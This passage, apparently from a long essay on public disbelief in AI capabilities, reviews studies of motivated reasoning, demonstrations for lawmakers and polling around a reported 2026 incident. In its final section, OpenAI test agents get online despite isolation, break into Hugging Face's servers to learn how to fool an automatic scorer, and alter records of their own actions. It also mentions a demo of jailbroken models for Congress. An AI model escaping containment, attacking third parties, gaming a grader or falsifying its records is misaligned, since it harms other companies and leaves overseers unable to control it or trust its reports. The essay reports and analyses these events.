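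That would make better data less likely to persuade clever sceptics. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

### What happened when others tried it

Most attempts to repeat the gun result have failed. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) report that one independent team, in Australia, reproduced it, six failed to and three got mixed results. One of the failures was *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), a study of 1,114 Americans. Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at reading tables on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine, even though one would expect political bias on these subjects.

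*Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether one of the failed replications was convincing, and Kahan argued that small, unrepresentative samples could explain such failures. Stagnaro and his co-authors therefore checked with one of the original authors that their panel was representative enough. They then gave 2,355 people from the panel the same numbers, presented as data on gun control or one of four other divisive topics.

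People were 9 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped just as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. On gun control, people with below-median numeracy even appeared more biased than those above the median. They did 19 points better when the answer suited their politics, compared with 2 points for the more numerate group. The partisan effect is therefore real but modest, and being good with numbers doesn't appear to make it worse. This is the best of the studies, so the claim that clever people are the most biased should probably be dropped unless a better study supports it.

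Another problem with applying these findings to AI is that the experiments test whether people can work out what a table shows, whereas capability denial is about belief. A person might read a chart of AI scores correctly and still not believe the scores.

### Different starting beliefs can look like bias

A deeper objection is that partisans might already hold different beliefs without any motive to protect them, because Republicans and Democrats read different news and know different people.

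People can think better of tests that agree with them without making a mistake, even though this looks like prejudice. For example, two people might hear that an AI system has passed a test. They agree that half of such tests are sound, giving the right answer 80% of the time, and that the other half are no better than a coin toss. Before hearing the result, one gave the system a 10% chance of having the ability and the other gave it 90%. By Bayes' rule, the doubter should now think there is a 34% chance that the test was sound, and the believer 60%.

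The result should also raise the doubter's estimate a little, from 10% to 17%. Leaving it unchanged, or lowering it, would be a better sign of bias than complaining about the test.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply this objection to the two standard kinds of experiment. One kind, which includes Kahan's gun study, presents the same method with a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, but an unwelcome conclusion is usually also surprising. The other presents the same information with an endorsement from the reader's own side or the opposing side, but people may simply think their own side is more reliable, in which case the experiment measures trust in the source. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument in 2019 about research on climate opinion.

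Someone who starts with a low estimate of AI capabilities will revise it after enough good evidence from sources they trust, but someone protecting an identity may not. If researchers can't tell these people apart, an official planning a public briefing can't either.

Stagnaro and his co-authors tried to separate the effect of identity from that of prior beliefs by first asking people what they believed about the topic. Controlling for those beliefs reduced the advantage of a politically welcome answer only from 9 points to 8. That is decent evidence for some identity effect, although survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so part of the remaining 8 points could come from beliefs they missed. The effect may also depend on the setting. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, which reports experiments on Barack Obama's health-care law, states its main finding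 in its title.

### Are beliefs about AI part of anyone's identity yet?

Kahan and his co-authors thought identity-protective reasoning was rare because very few factual questions become symbols of a group. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example. So far, AI seems closer to antibiotics than to guns, which do divide them.

Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports a May poll by The Economist and YouGov in which 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. A party will struggle to make the issue its own when most of its voters agree with the other party's voters. That question was about pace, but on capability, YouGov's spring survey found a seven-point gap between the parties in the share saying AI beats professionals at creating software, so that belief is not much of a marker of party identity either.

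Battiston and colleagues ran the most ambitious study of why AI hasn't split people. They preregistered a survey of 11,418 people in three countries, with 3,700 to 4,000 in each. One group read a statement by a fictitious politician that automation and AI would bring higher productivity and new jobs. A second read that they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, a third read a balanced version, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a Change.org petition.

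In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Willingness to sign any petition was 45% in the control group. It fell by about 3 points after the optimistic or balanced statement and did not clearly change after the pessimistic one.

The statements mainly moved people whose views they contradicted, which is the opposite of what should happen if people were guarding an identity. Only people who had started out pessimistic became less keen on intervention after reading the optimistic statement, and those who worried more about jobs after reading the pessimistic one had mostly started out optimistic. Left-wing and right-wing respondents didn't differ significantly in their reactions. The researchers conclude that politicians have little to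 gain from raising the subject, which would explain why parties have mostly kept quiet about it.

This result fits the view that AI is not yet an identity issue, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Optimists have more room to become pessimistic than pessimists do, so some of the pattern may simply reflect where people started. Participants also couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about what they had read, whereas real voters can ignore such material. About two months later, a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants found no remaining effect on policy views. None of the outcomes measured what people think AI can do.

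More seriously, the politician in the statements was invented, so the experiment did not test loyalty to a real party leader. It also ended in early November 2024. An experiment run today with statements from Donald Trump and a leading Democrat might produce very different results.

The 2026 midterm campaign has at least brought AI closer to ordinary politics. According to Axios, developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter amid local resistance, and Morgan Stanley's analysts warned investors about public pushback in a note on the midterms. These disputes are about what gets built near people's homes, so voters can take part whatever they think AI can do. The disputes could still contribute to a party split over AI's capabilities if candidates on one side start calling it a scam and those on the other a miracle.

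Opinion on AI may also divide along lines other than party. In Kahan's climate study, the average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was an independent who leaned Democratic. Yet the two groups differed over climate risk by more than party and ideology would predict. A poll that breaks its results down only by party could miss a similar division over AI. Opinion could also divide by profession. An illustrator whose friends all refuse to use image generators has much the same reasons to keep quiet about a good one as Kahan's refinery worker has to keep quiet about the climate.

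### From disliking AI to disbelieving in it

People who argue with AI doubters on internet forums often describe a more personal cause. Someone dislikes AI because of its effect on jobs, art or electricity bills, and comes to believe that it is also no good at anything. Admitting that it works can feel like giving free advertising to a company they detest. This can happen without a group's influence, though friends who share the dislike would presumably strengthen the belief.

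It is plausible that disliking AI leads some people to underrate it, but the evidence beyond personal observation is weak. The best evidence is that Democrats and young people, who are more hostile to AI, also rate its software skills lower. This is a correlation between groups, and the cause could run the other way, since an AI tool that keeps making mistakes gives people a good reason to dislike it.

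Trends over time suggest that negative views of AI don't have a large effect on how people rate its abilities. Axios cites YouGov polling in which negative views rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. If a quarter of those new critics had also come to think AI was worse than people at a given task, the share saying so would have risen by about four points. Gallup's ratings instead moved slightly in AI's favor. AI systems improved over the same years, which could have hidden a small negative effect.

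Psychologists call the tendency to judge a thing by how one feels about it the affect heuristic. People who dislike a technology tend to rate its risks as high and its benefits as low. But people can think a technology is risky and useless and still consider it extremely capable, as most would a nerve agent. The heuristic therefore predicts that people who dislike AI will call it dangerous and unhelpful, which they do, but it doesn't clearly predict that they will call it incompetent.

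Dislike might work indirectly, by keeping people away from AI so that their impressions become outdated. If so, using a strong system would still be the remedy. The age figures don't fit this explanation well, since young adults use AI more than over-65s do and still rate its software skills lower.

Some people who say AI's capabilities are overstated may be expressing dislike of AI rather than a belief about what it can do. When a property executive told graduates at a commencement ceremony this spring that AI is the next industrial revolution, they booed her. Perhaps they thought she was wrong, but they were about to look for jobs, and it seems at least as likely that they thought she was right. Answers to pollsters can express dislike too. Researchers could test for this by paying people for accurate guesses about what a named system scored on a named test, as Battiston and colleagues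 paid for accuracy on their factual questions. If people who dislike AI then guess about as high as everyone else, they know what it can do and were telling the pollster how they feel.

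## Does watching or using AI change people's minds?

The obvious approach is to show a strong AI system at work to people who have never seen one. Organisers of such demonstrations say they are effective and quote many impressed visitors, but don't report whether anyone's beliefs were different, or more accurate, a month later. The experiments on using AI are more careful, though none quite tests whether seeing a strong system persuades a doubter.

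### What a demonstration can prove

In a *demonstration*, a presenter has an AI system perform a task in front of an audience. If the presenter chose and rehearsed the task, an honest demonstration proves that the system can do it at least once. That is enough to refute "no AI system can do X", but it shows almost nothing about how often the system succeeds. If a system succeeds at three tasks in ten, a presenter who tries it on twenty tasks beforehand has a 96% chance of finding at least three successes. An audience that sees only three of the successes can't tell this system from one that never fails.

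Letting the audience pick the task for a live demonstration prevents the presenter from choosing a favorable one, but a single success still proves little about reliability. Suppose a viewer thinks the system is equally likely to have a 90% success rate or a 30% success rate. By Bayes' rule, one success should raise the viewer's probability that the rate is 90% from 50% to 75%, and one failure should lower it from 50% to about 13%.

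Only repeated use can show how reliable a system is. Someone who gives it the same kind of work every week can find out whether it always completes the same 70% of tasks, like Narayanan's dependable agent, or is erratic, like his other one. They can find this out only if they check its answers and keep some count of how often they are right. Even then, they learn only about the system they use, which may be an old or free one.

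### Workers with an algorithm for a boss

A field experiment in 2023 gave people a personal, though unusual, encounter with AI and measured their attitudes days later.

The researchers recruited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In a first survey, they asked whether predictive algorithms should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to parole and who gets food stamps. They also offered the workers two follow-up jobs, a dull one for $1 and a more flattering one for $3. Three days later, the workers learned which job they had got. The researchers told some that an algorithm had chosen and others that a named member of staff had. In fact the researchers had assigned the jobs at random, and both involved the same task of reading eight expert comments and rating their tone.

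The researchers also randomly varied which comments workers read. Some workers read eight comments about AI, seven of them favourable for one group and seven unfavourable for another, while others read about fashion. Four to seven days after the job, the researchers asked workers again about algorithms in government, using a survey that seemed to come from a different employer. In all, 1,502 workers completed it.

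Being managed by an algorithm made no detectable difference to these policy views, whether it had given the worker the good job or the bad one. On a standardised index of eight questions, the estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the largest was only about 0.025. Favourable comments about AI moved the index by 0.043 to 0.045 towards support, and the change was still present days later.

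The comments had a large effect on some questions but little on parole. Favourable comments raised support by 12 percentage points for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and unfavourable ones lowered it by 8. Workers who were initially sceptical also became more supportive after reading favourable comments, which suggests they were not protecting a fixed view.

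When asked later, 73% of workers with an algorithmic boss correctly said that an algorithm had assigned them. Workers with an algorithmic boss were also less satisfied and put in less effort than those with a human boss.

The experiment doesn't show that reading about AI changes minds while experiencing it does not, because the workers never saw AI do anything. No algorithm had judged them, and they could not have known whether its supposed judgement was right. Being told "the algorithm picked you for the $1 job" is an experience of AI, but it gives them almost no evidence about what AI can do.

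The study also measured policy preferences, not beliefs about what AI can do. Someone can think that an algorithm predicts reoffending better than a judge does and still want a judge to decide. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which was then less than three months old. The study does show, more narrowly, that a personal encounter with AI, even one that annoys people enough to make them work less hard, need not change what they want the government to do with it.

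### Using a chatbot and misjudging it

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 600 American adults to predict how long simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists, would take with and without a chatbot. They randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks either alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

People expected the chatbot to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, a saving small enough to be due to chance. They estimated their unaided speed well but thought a task would take 43 seconds with the chatbot, when it took 86. Writing or pasting in the request alone took 49 seconds. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot made people ten seconds slower.

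In a further study, Yu and colleagues had some of 592 participants start with two tasks using AI, while others did two tasks alone or none at all. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had started alone. Starting with AI also made people's beliefs about speed less accurate. They were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose the chatbot took about seven seconds longer.

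The experience was very short, and participants got no feedback because the researchers had hidden the timer. People might do better after a month of use, or if someone told them their times. Yu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which AI assistance unexpectedly slowed professional software developers by 19%, so the problem may extend beyond trivial tasks.

The error is about how much time AI saves, though, not what it can do, since GPT-4o can add 27 and 56. A person who overestimates how convenient a chatbot is could still badly underestimate what a stronger system can do, and using AI only for sums and spelling would do nothing to correct that. What people learn from using AI must depend heavily on what they use it for.

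That may be why some people who argue with AI doubters favour coding agents. One forum commenter reports that the only thing that has occasionally worked on sceptical friends is giving them one to try. This is an anecdote from somebody who already thinks AI is powerful, but a coding agent does a long piece of work, and the doubter can run the finished program to see whether it does what they asked. YouGov's finding that heavy users rate AI more highly is also consistent with the idea that using AI raises people's opinion of it, although people who think highly of AI presumably use it more.

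### Demonstrations for lawmakers

Members of Congress and their staff have had many chances to watch AI systems, often from groups that wanted something from them.

In April 2026, a counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security gave House members a closed-door session with "jailbroken" models, which lack the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Members asked the models their own questions about violence and weapons and got answers within seconds, according to a Politico report reprinted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). The researchers also presented results in which a model with safeguards refused a harmful request and a model without them complied with the same request. Representative August Pfluger called it "really scary".

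The session was good evidence that people can remove safeguards and that the resulting tools are easy to get, but weaker evidence of how capable the models are. A member could see that a model answered a question about weapons, but probably couldn't tell whether the answer would work, since a confident wrong answer looks much like a correct one. The organisers also concealed the models' names, which is sensible for safety but means a doubter can't repeat the test. A member could have left much more frightened of AI without learning more about how capable it is.

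The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, held a hands-on exhibition in a House office building in February 2025. *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), which the group published two days later, says that research groups from 14 universities demonstrated risks from biological design, faked audio and misleading information about drones. It reports that many congressional staff attended and names one member of Congress who did, Bill Foster. The group said it was confident that the event would help motivate Congress to legislate, but this is the organiser's hope, not evidence of an effect.

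CivAI, a nonprofit founded by two software engineers, personalizes its demonstrations. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a May 2025 event in Sacramento where it showed California legislative staff how AI could produce fraudulent emails, cloned voices and false news about real people. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal let the founders use his likeness and called the result "a wake-up call", but he was already a technology entrepreneur on the privacy committee and may have known about the risks. An Arizona election-security official who gave CivAI's demonstration to county officials said that more of them now tell him they "really get it".

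CivAI's aims are unusually relevant to beliefs about AI capabilities. Its founders don't pitch particular policies, and one of them, Siddharth Hiregowdara, told Pluribus News that he wants lawmakers to act on the present state of the technology rather than an outdated impression of it. Faked voices are of limited use for this, because a viewer can accept that AI can imitate a person and still believe that it can't write software or reason about law.

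Other demonstrations present AI as useful. The National AI Association's *AI on the Hill Demo Night* advertised start-ups showing "real, working AI products" to policymakers on Capitol Hill, and Tech Jobs for Good's *AI on the Hill Demo Night* gives the date as 10 February 2026. The Congressional App Challenge, a student coding competition, promised in *See How Congress Is Actually Learning AI* that teenagers would show hundreds of lawmakers apps built around AI. The sources for both events are invitations, so they describe the organisers' plans but not how visitors reacted.

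None of these accounts reports what the audience believed before and after. Reactions on the day are poor evidence, since guests are polite, reporters quote the most striking reactions, and the people who attend are likely to be interested already. Measuring the effect wouldn't be hard. An organiser with forty interested offices could randomly assign twenty to attend in March and twenty in May. In April, staff in all forty would estimate how many of ten described tasks a named system can complete, rate how dangerous they think AI is, and say which bills they support. Comparing the two groups would show which of these answers, if any, the March session had changed. CivAI's *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* reports more than 100 briefings so far, which would have been enough for a good study.

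### Flat-earthers under the midnight sun

Direct observation can sometimes move even people who have built a public identity around a belief. In December 2024 Will Duffy, a Colorado pastor, took four people who believe the Earth is flat and four who don't to Antarctica, after inviting 24 of each. If the Earth is a globe, the midsummer sun there stays up for 24 hours, which is impossible on most flat-earth models and which many believers denied. IFLScience's *What Happened During Flat-Earthers' Final Experiment in Antarctica* reports that Duffy said before leaving that he would concede a flat Earth if the sun was not visible for 24 hours.

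The sun stayed up, and all four flat-earthers admitted it, but they disagreed about what it showed. Jeran Campanella, a well-known flat-earth YouTuber, accepted that his model was wrong. Austin Whitsitt told viewers that the observation was "a singular data point" and did not prove the Earth is a globe, according to ScienceAlert.

Many believers at home reportedly dismissed the trip. Some said the travellers had filmed in a studio or in front of a green screen. A participant in the forum thread *The Final Experiment* describes Whitsitt spending hours answering such claims while his former supporters called him a liar. ChurchLeaders' *Pastor Takes Flat-Earthers to Antarctica* adds that some people vilified Duffy. No one seems to have counted how many quieter believers changed their minds, so the evidence that the community was unmoved covers only its loudest members.

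The trip proves very little, because it involved only four volunteers, the only ones out of 24 who were willing to go and look. People who doubt AI also have far better reasons than flat-earthers do. Still, the trip illustrates a problem with trying to persuade a group by persuading a few of its members. Seeing the sun convinced the volunteers, but everyone else had only their word and some video, and the volunteers lost their standing by changing their minds. Closed demonstrations for lawmakers have the same weakness, because a member who comes out convinced can't show constituents what happened in the room.

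Whitsitt's reply that the midnight sun was a single data point would be much more reasonable if he had been talking about AI. Seeing the midnight sun once is enough to rule out any model on which it can't happen, but one successful task is only a single data point about how often an AI system succeeds.

### Ten tasks that the sceptic chooses

The best objection to demonstrations is that presenters show their successes. The answer is to let the sceptic choose the tasks and to show every result. A reasonable version would go like this:

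1. The sceptic picks ten tasks from their own work, each of which a competent colleague could finish in an hour and a third person could mark as right or wrong. The presenter doesn't see them beforehand.
2. Both sides write down the exact model, its tools and settings, the time limit, what counts as a pass, and how many passes they expect.
3. The sceptic runs the model, which gets one attempt at each task without hints.
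4. An experienced colleague does the same ten tasks under the same time limit, without AI.
5. The third person marks all twenty answers without knowing which are the model's.
6. Everyone sees all ten of the model's results beside the colleague's, failures included.

Suppose the sceptic is a legislative aide who thinks AI is useless for her job. Her tasks include finding every existing law that a draft bill would amend, checking a page of citations, and working out the cost of a tax credit from a table. She expects three passes. The model gets eight and her colleague gets nine. (These results are invented.)

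If the model's true success rate on such tasks were 30%, it would pass eight or more out of ten only about once in 600 sessions, so the aide should give up her estimate. The presenter can't claim a success rate of 80%, though, because eight out of ten is compatible with anything from about 44% to 97%. One extra pass doesn't show that the colleague is better, either. Ten tasks are far too few to establish a high success rate, since even a system that fails a quarter of the time will get ten out of ten in about 6% of sessions.

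The aide should also look closely at the two failures. If the model confidently invented a citation, she has good reason to keep checking its citations, and the presenter should say so before she does. Showing the failures also makes the eight successes more believable, just as a company's good news is more believable when it also publishes its bad news.

Sceptics will choose tasks on which they expect AI to fail. That's fine, as long as everyone treats the score as a probable underestimate of how AI performs on ordinary work. To estimate that performance, the aide could draw ten tasks at random from last month's files. Using private files also makes it unlikely that the answers were in the model's training data, though she would need permission to put the files into an outside system.

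It is worth running each task three times, because a single score doesn't show whether the model passes the same tasks every time. It is also worth running the ten tasks on a model from two years earlier. This would address the claim that progress has stopped, and people who assume that computers could always do this sort of thing would see an older system fail at it.

The written predictions matter most for capability denial. Suppose the aide expected three passes and saw eight. If she still expects three next time, her doubt is no longer in proportion to the evidence. If she now expects six or seven, she has changed her mind sensibly, even if she dislikes AI as much as ever. This procedure may or may not persuade more people than an ordinary demonstration, but it would give them better evidence.

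### Could a good demonstration speed AI up?

Some people who worry about AI also worry about convincing others that it works. A legislator who learns that AI is more capable than he thought might want to regulate it, or might want his country to have more of it before China does. The forum commenter who recommends coding agents shares this worry, and says that a disturbing number of people who become convinced don't think through the consequences, and that many safety researchers have ended up making AI more capable.

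The experiments give this worry some support. In Yu and colleagues' study, doing two tasks with a chatbot made people much more likely to choose one again, even when it wasn't helping. In the field experiment, favourable information about AI affected policy views more than unfavourable information did. A hands-on session that goes well could easily create customers, whose payments fund further development.

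But people can want to use AI without wanting it to advance faster. In Pew's polling, many Americans use chatbots and still think AI is advancing too quickly. So many people already use AI that a few hundred congressional staff would add almost nothing to consumer demand. The risk of raising demand is greater with officials who control military budgets, research subsidies or large purchases, since one of them can create a lot of demand alone.

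Showing only frightening demonstrations would not remove that risk, because a defence official may want to buy a dangerous capability. It would also give people a lopsided picture of what AI can do. A better precaution is to ask participants afterwards what they now think AI can do and whether they want its development to go faster or slower. An organiser who wants caution should check this early and stop running the sessions if they keep making people favour faster development.

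## Do real AI incidents change people's minds?

A real incident avoids the main weakness of a demonstration, because nobody chose it to impress an audience. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Polls have not clearly shown the shift in opinion we would expect if events persuade people where arguments don't. But few published polls repeat a question from before July, and none of those discussed here asked people directly what AI can do, so they can't rule out that the incident changed some minds.

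### What happened, and who checked it

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It publicly admitted its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

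The agents were taking a hacking test with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access. They got online anyway, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

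The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its investigation, and Hugging Face published its own technical account in late July. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

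Their report also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents broke in to get the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI added that the attack could not have raised their scores, because its own version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to get past.

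### Polls from before and after

The closest match between polls is on the pace of AI development. In May, a YouGov poll for The Economist found that 71% of Americans thought it was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults said so in an AP-NORC poll in late September.

This probably isn't a real fall, since two pollsters using different words can easily differ by seven points. Before anyone had heard of the breach, the share of independents telling YouGov "too fast" or "too quickly" dropped from 69% in the May poll to 59% three weeks later, when YouGov asked a similar question. Answer options matter too. In February, 63% of people told Pew Research Center "too quickly", but that share rises to 75% excluding the 16% who were "not sure".

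The age pattern also reversed between May and September. In the May poll, over-65s were the age group most likely to say AI was moving "too fast", at 79%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In September, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, the Los Angeles Times reports.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll asked the same question in August and September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of 1,277 adults said in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. But both polls came after OpenAI's admission, and chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points between two polls of this size.

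A poll this size would also miss a fairly large effect on the people who noticed the incident. Suppose 30% of Americans heard about the breach, and it changed the minds of one in ten of them. The national figure would move by three points, too little to distinguish from chance.

In October, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about something much closer to the incident. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities in both parties. The question was about risk, but the answers also reflect some beliefs about capability, because someone who thought AI was useless at hacking would be unlikely to call the risk high. There is no comparable figure from before July.

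| Poll, 2026 | Result | Nearest earlier figure | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | None on the same question | Risk perception |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | 39% say AI's impact on society is negative | 36% in August | General attitude |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | 55% say slowing AI down would be good | None reported | Policy preference |
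| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 71% in May, from YouGov | Risk perception and policy preference |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 73% see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems | None reported | Risk perception, and some capability belief |

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in June, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In October, 33% of adults told ABC's pollsters that there was a high risk of this. These results don't establish a trend, because one poll asked voters what was "likely" and the other asked adults about "high risk". Jain's poll also found that only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. An incident might raise that share without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

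### Why the polls can't isolate the breach

Other events between July and October could also have changed people's answers. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Candidates were arguing about data centres before the midterm elections.

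Concern was growing before the breach as well. YouGov found in 2025 that more people were worried about AI ending the human race than in March of that year. The parties were also moving apart before the summer's events. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in June, a reversal from 2023, when the figures were 46% and 59%. So the summer's events alone may not explain the wider gap in AP-NORC's poll, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, compared with 77% and 68% in YouGov's May poll.

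The size of the party gap depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. CBS News, polling in the same week, found that views did not closely follow party. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a mid-September Politico survey whose answers add up to 72% on the left and 61% on the right seeing at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The article emphasises how alike the two sides' fears are, more than this 11-point gap supports. The gap in support for a pause was slightly larger, with 58% on the left and 44% on the right in favour.

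The Annenberg Public Policy Center could run a better study by questioning its panel a third time, since the second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's admission. A third round could show which people had since changed their views on risk and policy. It would not show whether they had changed their views on capability, or separate the effect of the breach from that of other news.

Researchers could isolate the effect of reading about the incident with an *information treatment*, in which they show a message to randomly chosen participants. One group could read Hugging Face's account, another OpenAI's and a third the outside investigators', while a control group read about something else. All four groups would then say what they think AI agents can do, how dangerous they are and what the government should do. The experiment would show whether the facts persuade people and whether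 the source matters, though it would not reproduce weeks of headlines and arguments with friends.

### What extreme weather does to climate beliefs

Climate researchers have studied the effect of events on opinion for much longer, and have found that it is usually small. In *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* (2012), Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin matched Americans' survey answers to their local weather. People were one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming for roughly every 3°F that the past week had been warmer than normal, but the effect soon faded. David Konisky and colleagues found in 2016 that recent extreme weather modestly raised concern about climate change, while older events had no effect. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (2019), a review of 73 papers by Peter Howe and colleagues, found mixed evidence, with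 some support for a weak effect.

Wildfires can have larger effects on votes in some places. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) studied ballot measures in California. Support for costly climate-related measures was 5 to 6 percentage points higher within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire, but the effect almost disappeared beyond 15 kilometres and was close to zero in Republican areas.

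One hot week is poor evidence about the climate, so people are right not to change their minds much because of it. The Hugging Face breach is much better evidence about AI, because a single case is enough to refute the claim that no AI system can break into a real company without a person directing the attack. But almost nobody experienced the breach directly, as people do a heatwave. Nearly everyone had to rely on what others said about it, like voters hundreds of kilometres from a fire.

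The party difference seen with fires may not apply to AI incidents. Fires influenced voters in Democratic areas, who were presumably more ready to connect the fires with climate change. Between the May and September polls, Democrats' answers about the pace of AI hardly changed, while Republicans became less likely to say "too fast".

### How a sceptic might read the breach

The story is probably not marketing, although some people will suspect that it is. OpenAI's first statement does contain some promotion, describing the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and inviting security teams to apply for access to its models. But Hugging Face, which had no reason to promote OpenAI's products, announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted anything. OpenAI then had to make the embarrassing admission that its agents had been inside another company's systems for days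 without its knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on earlier signs.

The view that this was an ordinary security failure has better support. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. OpenAI accepts much of this criticism, though it also concluded that the agents' behaviour was as much to blame as its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Poor monitoring explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not how they got into a second company's servers, which took skill and involved finding previously unknown flaws. Even someone who blames OpenAI's security for the whole incident would therefore have to raise their estimate of what AI can do.

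Another reading is that the agents were just doing what they had been told, since they were taking a hacking test. An early report by Fortune (2026) said that they weren't explicitly hacking Hugging Face and may not have considered their actions cheating. Later evidence contradicts this for at least some of the agents. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Other agents altered records of their own actions to fool the scorer. But Forlini reports that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't fully check this reading.

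Sceptics are also right to ask about the conditions of the breach, which make it weak evidence about what one agent could do in an ordinary product. Hundreds of agents pooled their work, with reduced safeguards, and some had far more computing power for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy. The model that led the attack was an internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, reproduced part of the attack, but also with reduced safeguards.

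People who already fear AI can misread the breach too. These agents seem to have been trying to get a good test score and going about it badly, so the breach doesn't show that AI systems in general want to escape human control.

### Disclosing an incident so that people understand it

People form a view of an incident within days, so companies should publish a short account quickly. It should include the names of the models, any safeguards that were off, roughly how many agents took part and how much computing power they used, whether a person directed them, and what investigators don't yet know. Readers need this information to judge what the incident shows about AI's capabilities. Companies can withhold technical details until the makers of the affected software have fixed the flaws.

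Early accounts will contain mistakes. OpenAI's mistaken account of the agents' motive went uncorrected for weeks, and METR and Redwood told Fortune that the media had commonly repeated it. OpenAI later added dated updates to its July statement. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of public reporting, because they let readers see what a company knew at the time, which a silent change would hide. Dated corrections also give sceptics less reason to suspect that the company is making up its story as it goes along.

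The outside investigation was useful, but OpenAI asked for it and limited its scope to 26 June through 13 July. The agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July, so the investigators did not cover the final week, when OpenAI still hadn't noticed them. Readers who think OpenAI controlled the investigation have reason to give its result less weight.

METR wants more independent investigations. It suggests narrow early inquiries that would give the public basic facts quickly, according to The Decoder. It says investigators conducting a thorough inquiry need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models themselves and a way to search the training data. Air-crash investigators would consider much of this normal. Such access would be easier to arrange if the law required companies to report incidents, because the company under investigation would not then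 set the terms.

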